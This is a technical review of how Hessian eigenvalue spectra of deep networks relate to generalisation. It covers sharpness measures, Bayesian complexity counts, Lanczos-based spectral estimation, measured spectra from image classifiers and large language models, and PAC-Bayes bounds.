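# The Hessian eigenspectrum as a predictor of generalisation in deep networks, and its limits

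## The Hessian, its eigenvalues and what it means to generalise

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Its eigenvalues measure how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Since the 1990s researchers have asked whether they also predict how well the network will generalise, that is, perform on data outside the training set. The usual conjecture is that a network at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly, will generalise better than one at a sharp minimum. Interest grew after 2016, when Keskar and colleagues reported that training on large batches of examples, which tends to lower test accuracy, also ends in sharper minima. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, counts that result among the evidence for the conjecture. The question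 is still open. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, begin by observing that many widely used measures correlate only weakly with generalisation. One difficulty is that the Hessian may have a thousand or a billion eigenvalues, so the same minimum can be flat by one measure and sharp by another.

### Training loss, test error and the gap between them

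Training adjusts the weights w to lower the training loss, which is the average penalty ℓ over m training examples:

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ)

For a classifier, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss that matters in use is the population loss, the expected penalty on a fresh example from the same source. Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the population loss minus the training loss. Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, so they estimate the gap as the test loss, measured on examples not used in training, minus the training loss. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, instead define the gap as the share of unseen examples that the network misclassifies minus the share of training examples that it misclassifies.

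A low training loss does not by itself guarantee that a model will generalise. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, fitted a logistic regression with 785 parameters to 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the model still memorised the training set, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. With the true labels it classified new images well, but it was so overconfident that its test cross-entropy was high unless they penalised large weights. A model can therefore have a low test error and a high test loss, so a claim that curvature "predicts generalisation" is incomplete without a stated measure of generalisation.

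The gap and the test error can also come apart. A network that guesses at random has a terrible test error and a gap of about zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. Only among networks that fit their training data about equally well do the two quantities rank models alike, and Jiang and colleagues accordingly trained every network until its cross-entropy reached the same threshold. (Some authors use the phrase for something else again. In Smith and Le, "generalization gap" means the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training.)

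A predictor of generalisation has to work without the test labels. Jiang and colleagues allow a measure to depend on the trained model, the optimiser and the training data, but not on a validation set, so the Hessian of the training loss qualifies.

### Curvature, direction by direction

Suppose training has reached weights w, and someone moves them by a small vector δ. The second-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

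L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to weights i and j. At a minimum the gradient is zero and only the last term remains. H is symmetric, so a network with k weights has k mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_k, and H simply stretches each of them by its eigenvalue: Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. If cᵢ is the distance that δ covers along vᵢ, all the cross terms vanish and

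L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ²

Each eigenvalue is thus the second derivative of the loss along its eigenvector. In *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter picture surfaces of equal loss as ellipsoids with the eigenvectors as axes. The larger λ is, the shorter the ellipsoid is along that axis. A step of length 0.1 along a direction with λ = 10 raises the loss by 0.05. Along a direction with λ = 0.001, it takes a step of length 10 to raise the loss by the same amount.

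These directions also affect the network's predictions differently. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trained a small classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points in the plane and computed its whole spectrum. They then moved the weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the span of the 500 eigenvectors of lowest curvature. The classifier labelled every point as before. A move of 0.1 in the three directions of highest curvature changed its decision boundary substantially.

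All of this holds only for small δ, where the quadratic expansion is accurate. The spectrum describes the loss in the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights and does not measure how steeply the loss rises further out.

### Why a flat minimum might be a simple one

The best-known argument for flatness is based on the minimum description length principle. Hinton and van Camp state the principle in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993): the best model is the one that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the description of its errors on the data. A more complex model can always fit the training data better, but the principle penalises the extra complexity by including the model's own description in the total.

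In the mid-1990s Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, applied this idea to the shape of the loss. At a sharp minimum, a small error in a weight ruins the fit, so the weights must be specified to many digits. Many of the weights can be specified roughly at a flat minimum, so describing the network takes fewer bits. They fixed a tolerable error and drew a box around the trained weights, as wide along each weight's axis as that error allows. If the half-width of the box along weight i is Δᵢ, the number of bits is Σ −log Δᵢ, so a larger box means a shorter description. Their algorithm, flat minimum search, minimises the training error plus a multiple of this bit count.

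Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested flat minimum search on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, built so that no method can misclassify fewer than 9.27% of cases. In ten comparisons from equal starting points, ordinary training finished 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and flat minimum search finished 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. This result doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because the algorithm also switched off every hidden unit but one, and a smaller network might have done better whatever its curvature. On the description-length view, the two explanations are nearly the same, since a weight that no longer matters is a perfectly flat direction and needs no bits to describe. The distinction still matters a good deal for judging whether curvature itself improves generalisation. The theory behind the algorithm also depends on the assumptions that every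 minimum of the training error lies close to weights that the full, noise-free relation would favour, and that not all weights need exact values to model that relation.

Another intuition, which needs no coding argument, is that the test loss is a slightly different surface from the training loss, with its minimum displaced by some s from the trained weights. If the two surfaces have the same curvature, the trained network's test loss is ½ sᵀHs above the minimum, which for a given s is smaller when the valley is wide. *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (2021) derives a direct approximation in which wider minima have lower test loss, where earlier work had derived only upper bounds. The weak point of the intuition is s, because the data determine the weights poorly along flat directions. The displacement may well be largest where the curvature is smallest, so the extra loss need not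 be small.

### Four ways to summarise a spectrum

Comparing two networks by their spectra requires reducing each spectrum to a number. Papyan calls it natural to define curvature as some function of the spectrum, but says that designing the function "is not so simple". Four such functions recur in the literature.

The largest eigenvalue, λmax, determines how much the loss can rise when the weights move a distance of at most ρ from a minimum w. The loss rises most along the top eigenvector. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, note that the highest loss within this distance is L(w) + (ρ²/2)λmax.

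The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, determines the average rise in loss when the weights are randomly perturbed. If we add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight, each cᵢ² has expected value σ², so the expected rise in loss is (σ²/2) Σ λᵢ. Cheng and colleagues use the same identity but scale the noise on each weight to the weight's size.

The remaining two summaries come from Bayesian statistics and need one more ingredient. Before seeing any data, give each weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero with precision α, which means a standard deviation of 1/√α. This is the Bayesian counterpart of a penalty on large weights. Data with curvature λ along some direction narrow the standard deviation there to 1/√(λ + α), a shrinkage by the factor √(1 + λ/α). Taking the logarithm and adding over all directions gives the log-determinant term:

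½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/α)

With natural logarithms this is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The formula is a smoother version of the description-length idea. If Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box is rotated so that its edges follow the eigenvectors, the tolerable half-width along each edge is proportional to 1/√λ, so every fourfold increase in an eigenvalue adds one bit. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the total from going to minus infinity in flat directions, where the prior already limits the weights and the data add nothing. Smith and Le obtain the term as part of an approximation to the model evidence, the probability that a Bayesian model gives to the training data after averaging over its prior. Their formula has no 1 because they use the eigenvalues of the penalised loss, which are λ + α. In their account, minima with low curvature are simple because the parameters need no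 fine-tuning to fit the data.

The effective number of parameters counts directions instead of bits:

γ = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), which brought these methods to neural network researchers, derives this count for models that are linear in their weights. Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1 that measures how far the data move a weight from its prior value of zero towards the value that would fit the data best. The term is close to 1 when λ is far above α, because the data mostly determine the weight, and close to 0 when λ is far below α, because the prior does. In MacKay's setting the count is directly linked to overfitting, since each well-determined parameter typically absorbs about one unit of noise from the training data and a poorly determined one absorbs almost none. Maddox and colleagues applied the count to deep networks. When two networks with the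 same parameterisation both fit the training data well, they expect the one with the lower count to generalise better.

In both Bayesian formulas, λ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss summed over the m training examples. Eigenvalues of the average loss's Hessian must first be multiplied by m.

### Two spectra that disagree

Two networks each have 1,000 weights and the same training loss. Network A has ten eigenvalues of 10 and 990 of 0.001. Network B has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1. The eigenvalues are already on the summed scale, and α is 0.1.

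| Summary | A | B | Flatter or simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| λmax | 10 | 0.1 | B |
| Trace | 101 | 100 | about equal |
| ½ Σ log(1 + λ/α) | 28 | 347 | A |
| Effective number of parameters | 20 | 500 | A |

B is a hundred times flatter than A by the worst-case measure, and the two are equally flat by the average-case measure. By the Bayesian summaries, A is much simpler. Its weights take about 40 bits to describe, compared with 500 for B, and the data determine about 20 directions in A, compared with 500 in B. About half of A's 20 comes from its ten large eigenvalues, and the rest comes from the 990 tiny ones, which add only a hundredth each.

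The disagreement arises because both log(1 + λ/α) and λ/(λ + α) are concave functions of λ, so each extra unit of curvature in a direction adds less than the one before. With the trace held fixed, spreading the curvature evenly therefore maximises both sums. It also minimises λmax. So among all spectra with 1,000 non-negative eigenvalues and a trace of 100, B is both the flattest by λmax and the most complex by the Bayesian counts.

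The comparison also depends on α. When α is 1,000, it is much larger than every eigenvalue in both networks. Each effective number then falls to about 0.1, the trace divided by α, and the difference between A and B disappears.

Other summaries of the spectrum also depend on a setting, and changing it can reverse which network counts as sharper. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) lists two such summaries, the number of eigenvalues above a threshold and the logarithm of the product of the k largest eigenvalues. With the threshold at 1, A has ten eigenvalues above it and B has none, but at 0.01 A still has ten and B has a thousand. By the logarithm of the product, A is sharper for k below 20 and B for k above 20. The claim that flat minima generalise better is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which of these numbers should be small.

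### The step size puts a ceiling on λmax

λmax has a second role, in training itself. Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times the gradient from the weights at every step. On a quadratic loss the gradient along eigenvector i is λᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is now the distance from the minimum along that direction, so one step turns

cᵢ into cᵢ − ηλᵢcᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢ

The factor 1 − ηλᵢ is below −1 exactly when λᵢ > 2/η, and cᵢ then changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

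Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic that has eigenvalues of 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the threshold is about 22 and gradient descent converges. With η = 0.11, the threshold is about 18, and the weights oscillate more and more widely along the steep direction while converging along the other. In the example above, the step size can be at most 0.2 for A and 20 for B.

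When Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set, λmax tended to climb to 2/η and then hover at or just above it. Whereas gradient descent on a quadratic loss would diverge above this threshold, the networks' loss kept falling, though unevenly. This complicates using λmax as a predictor. Two copies of a network trained with different step sizes can end with different values of λmax because of the step size alone, and if their test errors also differ, the step size may be the common cause. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" only as a name for λmax and disclaim any link between it and generalisation.

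### Scoring a predictor with Kendall's τ

Studies that test these summaries usually train many networks, compute the summary for each one, and ask whether it ranks them in the same order as their generalisation gaps. The standard score is Kendall's τ. Go through every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. With no ties,

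τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0. Four networks make six pairs, so a measure that gets one pair wrong scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means only 70% of pairs are in the right order, where random guessing would average 50%. λmax and the effective number of parameters rank networks A and B above in opposite orders, so one measure gains a point on that pair and the other loses one, whichever network has the larger gap.

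A measure that contains no information about curvature can also achieve a respectable τ. Jiang and colleagues considered an imaginary measure that captures a network's depth perfectly but ranks networks of equal depth at random, and it would score τ = 0.362 among their networks. They therefore also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single training choice, such as depth, width or batch size, and average the results so that each choice counts equally. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this version, which they call the granulated coefficient. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still uses it because large differences in architecture or training settings can dominate a single correlation over all runs.

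## Measured spectra, from small image networks to a 120-billion-parameter language model

Computing any of these summaries requires the eigenvalues. A classifier with 28 million weights, small by present standards, has a Hessian with 784 trillion entries. Storing it would take about three petabytes, and the time needed to compute exact eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of weights. Researchers therefore infer the spectrum from the Hessian's products with vectors, which take little compute and don't require storing the matrix.

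### Estimating a spectrum from products

Fix a vector u. The derivative of the single number gᵀu with respect to the weights is Hu, so a second round of differentiation gives the product exactly, for the price of a few ordinary gradient computations. The alternative is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hu ≈ [g(w + εu) − g(w − εu)] / 2ε

The Lanczos algorithm turns such products into eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector and multiplies by H repeatedly, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. The repeated multiplication amplifies the components whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude, so the vectors soon capture the two ends of the spectrum. After q steps, the algorithm has compressed H into a q × q matrix T whose extreme eigenvalues are close to those of H. T has only q eigenvalues, so it cannot include all of the millions in between.

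A method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates them as a density instead. Write the random starting vector, scaled to length 1, as u = Σ bᵢvᵢ, where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of H. For any function f,

uᵀf(H)u = Σ bᵢ² f(λᵢ)

where f(H) is the matrix with the same eigenvectors as H and eigenvalues f(λᵢ). With k weights, each bᵢ² averages 1/k, so averaging over random starting vectors gives the mean of f over the whole spectrum. If f is a narrow Gaussian bump centred on some value, that mean is the density of eigenvalues near the value. T supplies the estimate Σ ωᵢ f(θᵢ), where the θᵢ are its eigenvalues and ωᵢ is the squared first entry of its i-th eigenvector. The estimate of uᵀf(H)u is exact when f is a polynomial of degree 2q − 1 or less, and good when some such polynomial comes close to f.

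Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the Hessian spectrum exactly. With 80 steps, the quadrature error was about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of double precision. They then used 90 steps on image classifiers with more than ten million weights. For a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers) trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the computation for one starting vector took about half as long as training.

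Their bump has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a plotted density can't distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.001 from zero. This is harmless for λmax but matters for the Bayesian summaries, which use a summed scale. With 50,000 examples, an eigenvalue of 0.001 becomes 50 on that scale, which is far from negligible unless the prior is very tight. The log-determinant is better estimated directly, with log(1 + λ/α) in place of the bump. Even then, a small α makes the function bend sharply near zero, where most of the eigenvalues are.

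### Ghosts, step sizes and precision

Rounding errors make the Lanczos vectors lose their perpendicularity, and the algorithm then returns spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found, known as ghosts. A reader who counts outliers on a plot of the spectrum may therefore count some of them twice. Restoring perpendicularity at every step prevents this, but it requires storing every vector, each as large as the network. In Ghorbani and colleagues' runs, the vectors took up as much memory as 90 copies of the model. Papyan skipped this step so that the computation would fit on a single graphics processor, accepted the ghosts, and estimated the top eigenvalues with a separate routine.

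The two-gradient formula is also sensitive to the step size ε. If ε is too large, the gradient no longer changes linearly over the step, and if it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested this on Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, using 1,000 samples of the kind of text it was trained on. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ the spectrum had clear isolated outliers. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the outliers vanished and the rest resembled the spectrum of a random matrix, so a bad step size gives a plausible but wrong result. The paper's error analysis recommends an ε of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for 32-bit arithmetic, but 10⁻² failed in the experiment, so it seems unwise to trust a formula for ε without testing a range of values.

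Other settings mattered less. Storing the Lanczos vectors in the 16-bit format bfloat16 barely changed the spectrum as long as the scalar arithmetic stayed in 32 bits. Using 30 times as much text also made little difference. Computation is no longer the main obstacle. Granziol and Juarev compute the two gradients with the model's weights split across many processors. One Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 64 sequences, took 9.4 seconds on eight processors.

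### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Levent Sagun and colleagues made the first histograms of Hessian eigenvalues in 2016 and 2017, for networks with only thousands of weights. According to Papyan, one network had two hidden layers of 30 units and was trained on synthetic clusters, and another had a single hidden layer of 70 units and was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Nearly all the eigenvalues lay in a bulk close to zero, and a few large ones lay outside it. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes. Sagun and colleagues proposed that the architecture shapes the bulk and the data determine the outliers.

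Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11, a convolutional classifier with 28 million weights, on several standard image datasets. To find out where the two parts come from, he split the Hessian in two:

H = G + R

G = (1/m) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ

R = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_c (∂ℓᵢ/∂z_c) ∇²z_c

Here z_c is the network's output for class c on example i, and ∇²z_c is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Aᵢ holds the second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the outputs. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the curvature that would remain if the outputs were linear in the weights. For cross-entropy and squared error, Aᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, and any negative curvature in H comes from R. The factor ∂ℓᵢ/∂z_c is the network's error on the example (under cross-entropy, the predicted probability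 minus 1 for the right class, and the predicted probability for the others), so R is zero when the network fits every example perfectly.

The split explains much of the bulk. G is a sum of m terms, each with rank no higher than the number of classes. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, its rank is at most 500,000, so in a network of 28 million weights at least 98% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero.

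Papyan's measurements link the outliers in H to G, which has outliers at about the same values, whereas R has none. A further decomposition of G explains the number of outliers. For each training example and each wrong class, it uses the gradient that the example would produce if that class were its label, weighted by the probability the network gives to that class. Averaging these weighted gradients over all examples with the same true label gives one vector per class. The part of G built from these vectors has rank at most the number of classes, and the outliers disappeared when Papyan subtracted it.

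In Papyan's measurements, most of the training Hessian's bulk came from R, which was never negligible beside G and was sometimes larger. Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020) appear to contradict this in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*. They computed the spectrum layer by layer in several image classifiers, found about one outlier per class in almost every layer, and reported that R's eigenvalues were mostly near zero. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because millions of tiny eigenvalues can still have a large sum. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the spectrum's total absolute size. λmax does not measure the contribution of these small eigenvalues.

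### Spectra through training

Ghorbani and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and spread of the current batch of examples, suppressed outlier eigenvalues. Removing it moved the largest eigenvalues far from the bulk, and adding it to networks without it shrank the outliers. When, in one comparison, they computed the mean and spread from the full training set instead of from each batch, the outliers returned and training slowed sharply, although λmax stayed about the same.

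They also tracked the spectrum of a ResNet-32 from initialisation. Its large negative eigenvalues disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of training, and from then on more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. The large eigenvalues shrank when the learning rate was cut at step 40,000. This is surprising because a smaller step size allows a larger λmax, and an earlier hypothesis held that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima. Removing the shortcuts from the ResNet-32 also made the loss flatter, whereas well-known visualisations had suggested the reverse. Sankar and colleagues likewise saw λmax and the trace fall during training, whereas Cohen and colleagues saw λmax rise under gradient descent on the full training set. A difference in sharpness between two networks may therefore come from a normalisation layer, a shortcut or a training schedule, and does not by itself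 imply a difference in test error.

On the small image collection CIFAR-10, a network can reach almost zero training loss, and the negative eigenvalues left at the end are small. The ResNet-18 on ImageNet could not fit its data so closely, and its negative eigenvalues had a total size of 0.434 in Ghorbani and colleagues' units, against 0.449 for the positive ones. This fits the role of the errors in R. The trace, which is the difference between the two totals, was only about 3% of the positive part. It makes the network look almost perfectly flat because upward and downward curvature nearly cancelled.

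### Class shares and depth

Sagun's suggestion that the data determine the outliers has an exact version for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the eigenvalues of G for such networks under squared error. They assume that the inputs are whitened, which means uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions, and that successive layers are balanced, so that they share the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along perpendicular directions). Suppose the inputs have unit variance, the network has D layers, and the largest class makes up a share p of the training set. At a solution with zero loss, the largest eigenvalue is

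λmax = D · p^(1 − 1/D)

For four layers and ten equally common classes, λmax is 0.71. It rises to 2.4 if one class makes up half of the data, and to its maximum of 4 if every example belongs to the same class. A network can solve that last task, even on new data, by always giving the same answer, so the easiest task has the sharpest solution in this family. Singh and colleagues point out that this conflicts with an earlier suggestion by Cohen and colleagues that simpler datasets lead to lower peak sharpness.

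Singh and colleagues trained networks on 5,000-image subsets of standard datasets, varying the share of one class. With whitened inputs, sharpness rose with the share of the largest class, as predicted, even when the layers were initially unbalanced. A tanh network behaved similarly. With raw images, sharpness had no consistent relation to the class share. Real inputs are rarely whitened, so the formula is more useful as evidence that the data affect λmax than for predicting its value on a real dataset.

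Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Depth, Not Data* that the Hessian of a deep linear network develops two clusters of non-zero eigenvalues even when the inputs and targets are perfectly balanced. All D layers contribute equally to the curvature for a pair of input and output directions if both carry signal, but only one layer contributes if just one of them does. Eigenvalues in the upper cluster are therefore about D times as large as those in the lower one. In a simulation with three layers and a target of rank 4, the upper cluster had 4² = 16 eigenvalues and the lower one had 72, and those in the upper cluster were about 3 times as large. This ratio also tracked depth in networks with tanh activations and two to seven layers.

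Depth probably isn't the main source of the outliers in image classifiers. A target of rank 10 would put 100 eigenvalues in the upper cluster, but the measured spectra have about ten outliers. Sagun's outliers were also a few orders of magnitude above the rest, a much larger gap than the depth of his networks could produce. However, depth and class shares both change λmax without changing how well the network generalises, so comparing λmax across datasets or architectures is risky.

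### Power laws

Another group of researchers describes the spectrum by a curve instead of two parts. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) ranks the eigenvalues from the largest down and fits

λ_j ≈ λ₁ · j^(−s)

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The fits cover roughly the top thousand eigenvalues, mostly of LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and the slope s served as a predictor of test performance across optimisers. The law failed for networks trained on large batches, the very case that revived interest in sharpness. Papyan had already seen a power law in one component, the R of a test-set Hessian, where the density of eigenvalues fell as |λ|^(−2.7). In terms of rank, that corresponds to s of about 0.6.

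Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, extended the fits to language models and made a stronger claim. They wrote in the published abstract that the power-law structure of a language model "can effectively predict generalization during training", while conventional sharpness measures become "nearly useless". The claim is weaker in the abstract on ByteDance's website, where the structure "can often predict generalization during training in some occasions". According to Granziol and Juarev, the tests covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

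The qualification "during training" matters because tracking one model across checkpoints is a much easier test than ranking separately trained models. Test loss and the spectrum both change steadily during a run, so almost anything else that changes steadily will correlate with them. A slope that ranked finished models of equal training loss by their test loss would be far stronger evidence.

### Language models are not at a minimum

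*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) uses 200 Lanczos steps to estimate Hessian eigenvalues for a language model with 6.6 million parameters. The 20 largest lay between 46.5 and 55.8, so no small group of them stood far above the others, although each Hessian-vector product averaged over only 20 text sequences. The trained weights were not at a true minimum, and the paper describes negative eigenvalues as typical of large networks after training.

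Granziol and Juarev measured much larger models. The spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was more consistent across step sizes than that of Pythia-160M, and they suggest that curvature becomes more stable as models grow, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. They also produced a spectral density for an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to their knowledge the first for a language model of that size. It had extremely large negative eigenvalues.

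That result comes from only ten Lanczos steps, without re-orthogonalisation, on Wikipedia text cut into sequences of 64 tokens (word fragments). Each starting vector therefore yields ten points for reconstructing the density of 120 billion eigenvalues, so the shape of the density deserves little confidence. The finding of negative curvature is more secure. In exact arithmetic, the eigenvalues of T lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, so too few steps can understate the size of the most negative eigenvalue but can't produce a negative eigenvalue if H has none. Numerical error could produce one, and although Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious sign of such error after so few steps, they don't report a sweep of ε for this model like the one for Pythia.

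The negative eigenvalues mean that the model is not at a minimum of the measured loss. This is hardly surprising, since OpenAI trained the model on undisclosed data by undisclosed methods, and the loss is measured on short fragments of Wikipedia. Granziol and Juarev infer that the model has not memorised the text and tentatively suggest a connection with hallucination, though they describe the plot as only indicative. Their inference about memorisation is weak, because a model can fail to minimise its loss on a given text for many reasons.

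Negative eigenvalues cause problems for the summaries. The log-determinant term is undefined once some λ falls below −α, and λ/(λ + α) falls outside the range 0 to 1 when λ is negative. Replacing H with G removes the negative eigenvalues, but it also discards R, which made up most of the bulk in Papyan's network.

### Curvature between layers

Many practical methods simplify H differently, keeping only the diagonal blocks, which describe the curvature within each layer, and setting everything between layers to zero. Some compression methods for language models do this, as do the Kronecker-factored estimates of model evidence discussed later. Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They multiplied H by a random vector, repeated the multiplication with the vector set to zero outside one layer, and compared that layer's part of the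 two products. The two parts would agree if the blocks between layers were negligible. The relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31, where perfect agreement would give 0 and 1.

No single block between layers has to be large for this to happen. Suppose a layer's own block contributes a vector of length 1 to the product, and each of the other 27 blocks in its row contributes one of length b in an unrelated direction. The cosine is then 1/√(1 + 27b²). A cosine of 0.31 gives b = 0.59 and a relative error of 0.95, almost exactly the measured error. Each block between layers then contributes less than the layer's own block, but the 27 contributions add up to a vector about three times as long.

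This helps reconcile the test with a theorem that seems to contradict it. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong et al., 2025) shows that the Hessian becomes block-diagonal as the number of classes goes to infinity, and language models have more than 10,000 classes, one for each token. But the theorem covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, and not a trained network of 28 layers, in which many modest blocks can add up.

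In a second test, on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to write code, Granziol and Juarev found a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine of about zero between the two vectors. This result is harder to interpret because the vectors differed by only 0.004 on average, and Granziol and Juarev estimate that a product computed in bfloat16 has an error of about 0.01. If the measurement used that format, rounding noise alone could make the vectors look unrelated.

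In linear networks, the error from dropping the off-diagonal blocks can be calculated exactly. For two layers and whitened inputs of unit variance, Singh and colleagues find that λmax is the sum of the squares of the two layers' largest singular values. An earlier analysis that assumed a block-diagonal Hessian gave only the larger of the two squares. When the layers are balanced, that is half the true value. With D balanced layers, the block-diagonal estimate is too small by a factor of D.

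## Theory: generalisation bounds and information criteria that contain curvature

λmax and the trace both change with class shares, depth and normalisation layers, so measuring them can't settle which summary of the spectrum bears on generalisation, or what else has to go with it. Two bodies of theory offer an answer by putting curvature into a formula. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") set an upper limit on the test error of a network with noise in its weights. Information criteria estimate the average generalisation gap when the training set is large.

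### The price of noisy weights

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for every prediction. It also needs a prior P, a distribution over weights that someone fixes before seeing the training data. By a theorem that David McAllester proved in 1999, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every choice of Q satisfies

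noisy test error ≤ noisy training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)] / (2(m − 1)) )

Both errors are averages over Q and lie between 0 and 1. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are improbable under P. Q may depend on the data, because the inequality holds for all Q at once.

The simplest choice makes both distributions Gaussian, with the same variance σ² for every weight. Q has its centre at the trained weights w, and P at some w₀, such as the origin or the random weights from which training started. As before, the noise raises the expected training loss by about (σ²/2) tr(H), where tr is the trace. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is r²/(2σ²), where r is the distance from w₀ to w. If L is a loss that stays between 0 and 1, and we drop the small term log(m/δ), then

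noisy test loss ≤ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr(H) + r / (2σ√(m − 1))

More noise costs more on a curved loss surface, but it also blurs the difference between w and w₀. The best compromise is

σ³ = r / (2 tr(H) √(m − 1))

at which the two extra terms add up to

(3/2) · [tr(H) r² / (4(m − 1))]^(1/3)

Take a network with a trace of 10 that ends at a distance of 10 from w₀ after training on 50,001 examples.

| σ | Curvature term | Distance term | Sum |
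|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

At the best σ, about 0.13, the noisy test loss is at most 0.26 above the training loss. This margin scales with the cube root of the trace, so halving it requires reducing the trace to an eighth of its value.

The trace enters only as a product with r², so curvature alone does not determine the bound. A second network that is four times flatter, with a trace of 2.5, but lies at a distance of 40 from w₀ has a limit of 0.41 above its training loss, which is worse than the first network's. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) concluded that sharpness should be judged together with the size of the weights. According to Cheng and colleagues, the paper's plots showed that adding the norm helped to explain differences between networks trained on true and on random labels that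 sharpness alone did not.

In a network with a million weights, noise with σ = 0.13 has a typical length of 130, thirteen times the distance r in the example. The quadratic approximation, which uses the Hessian at w, may also be inaccurate that far away.

### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it exceeds 1. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed to be the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Their networks had one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and learned to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. Bounds based on the architecture alone are vacuous here because they need at least as many examples as the network's VC dimension (the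 largest number of points it can label in every possible way), which is usually at least the number of weights.

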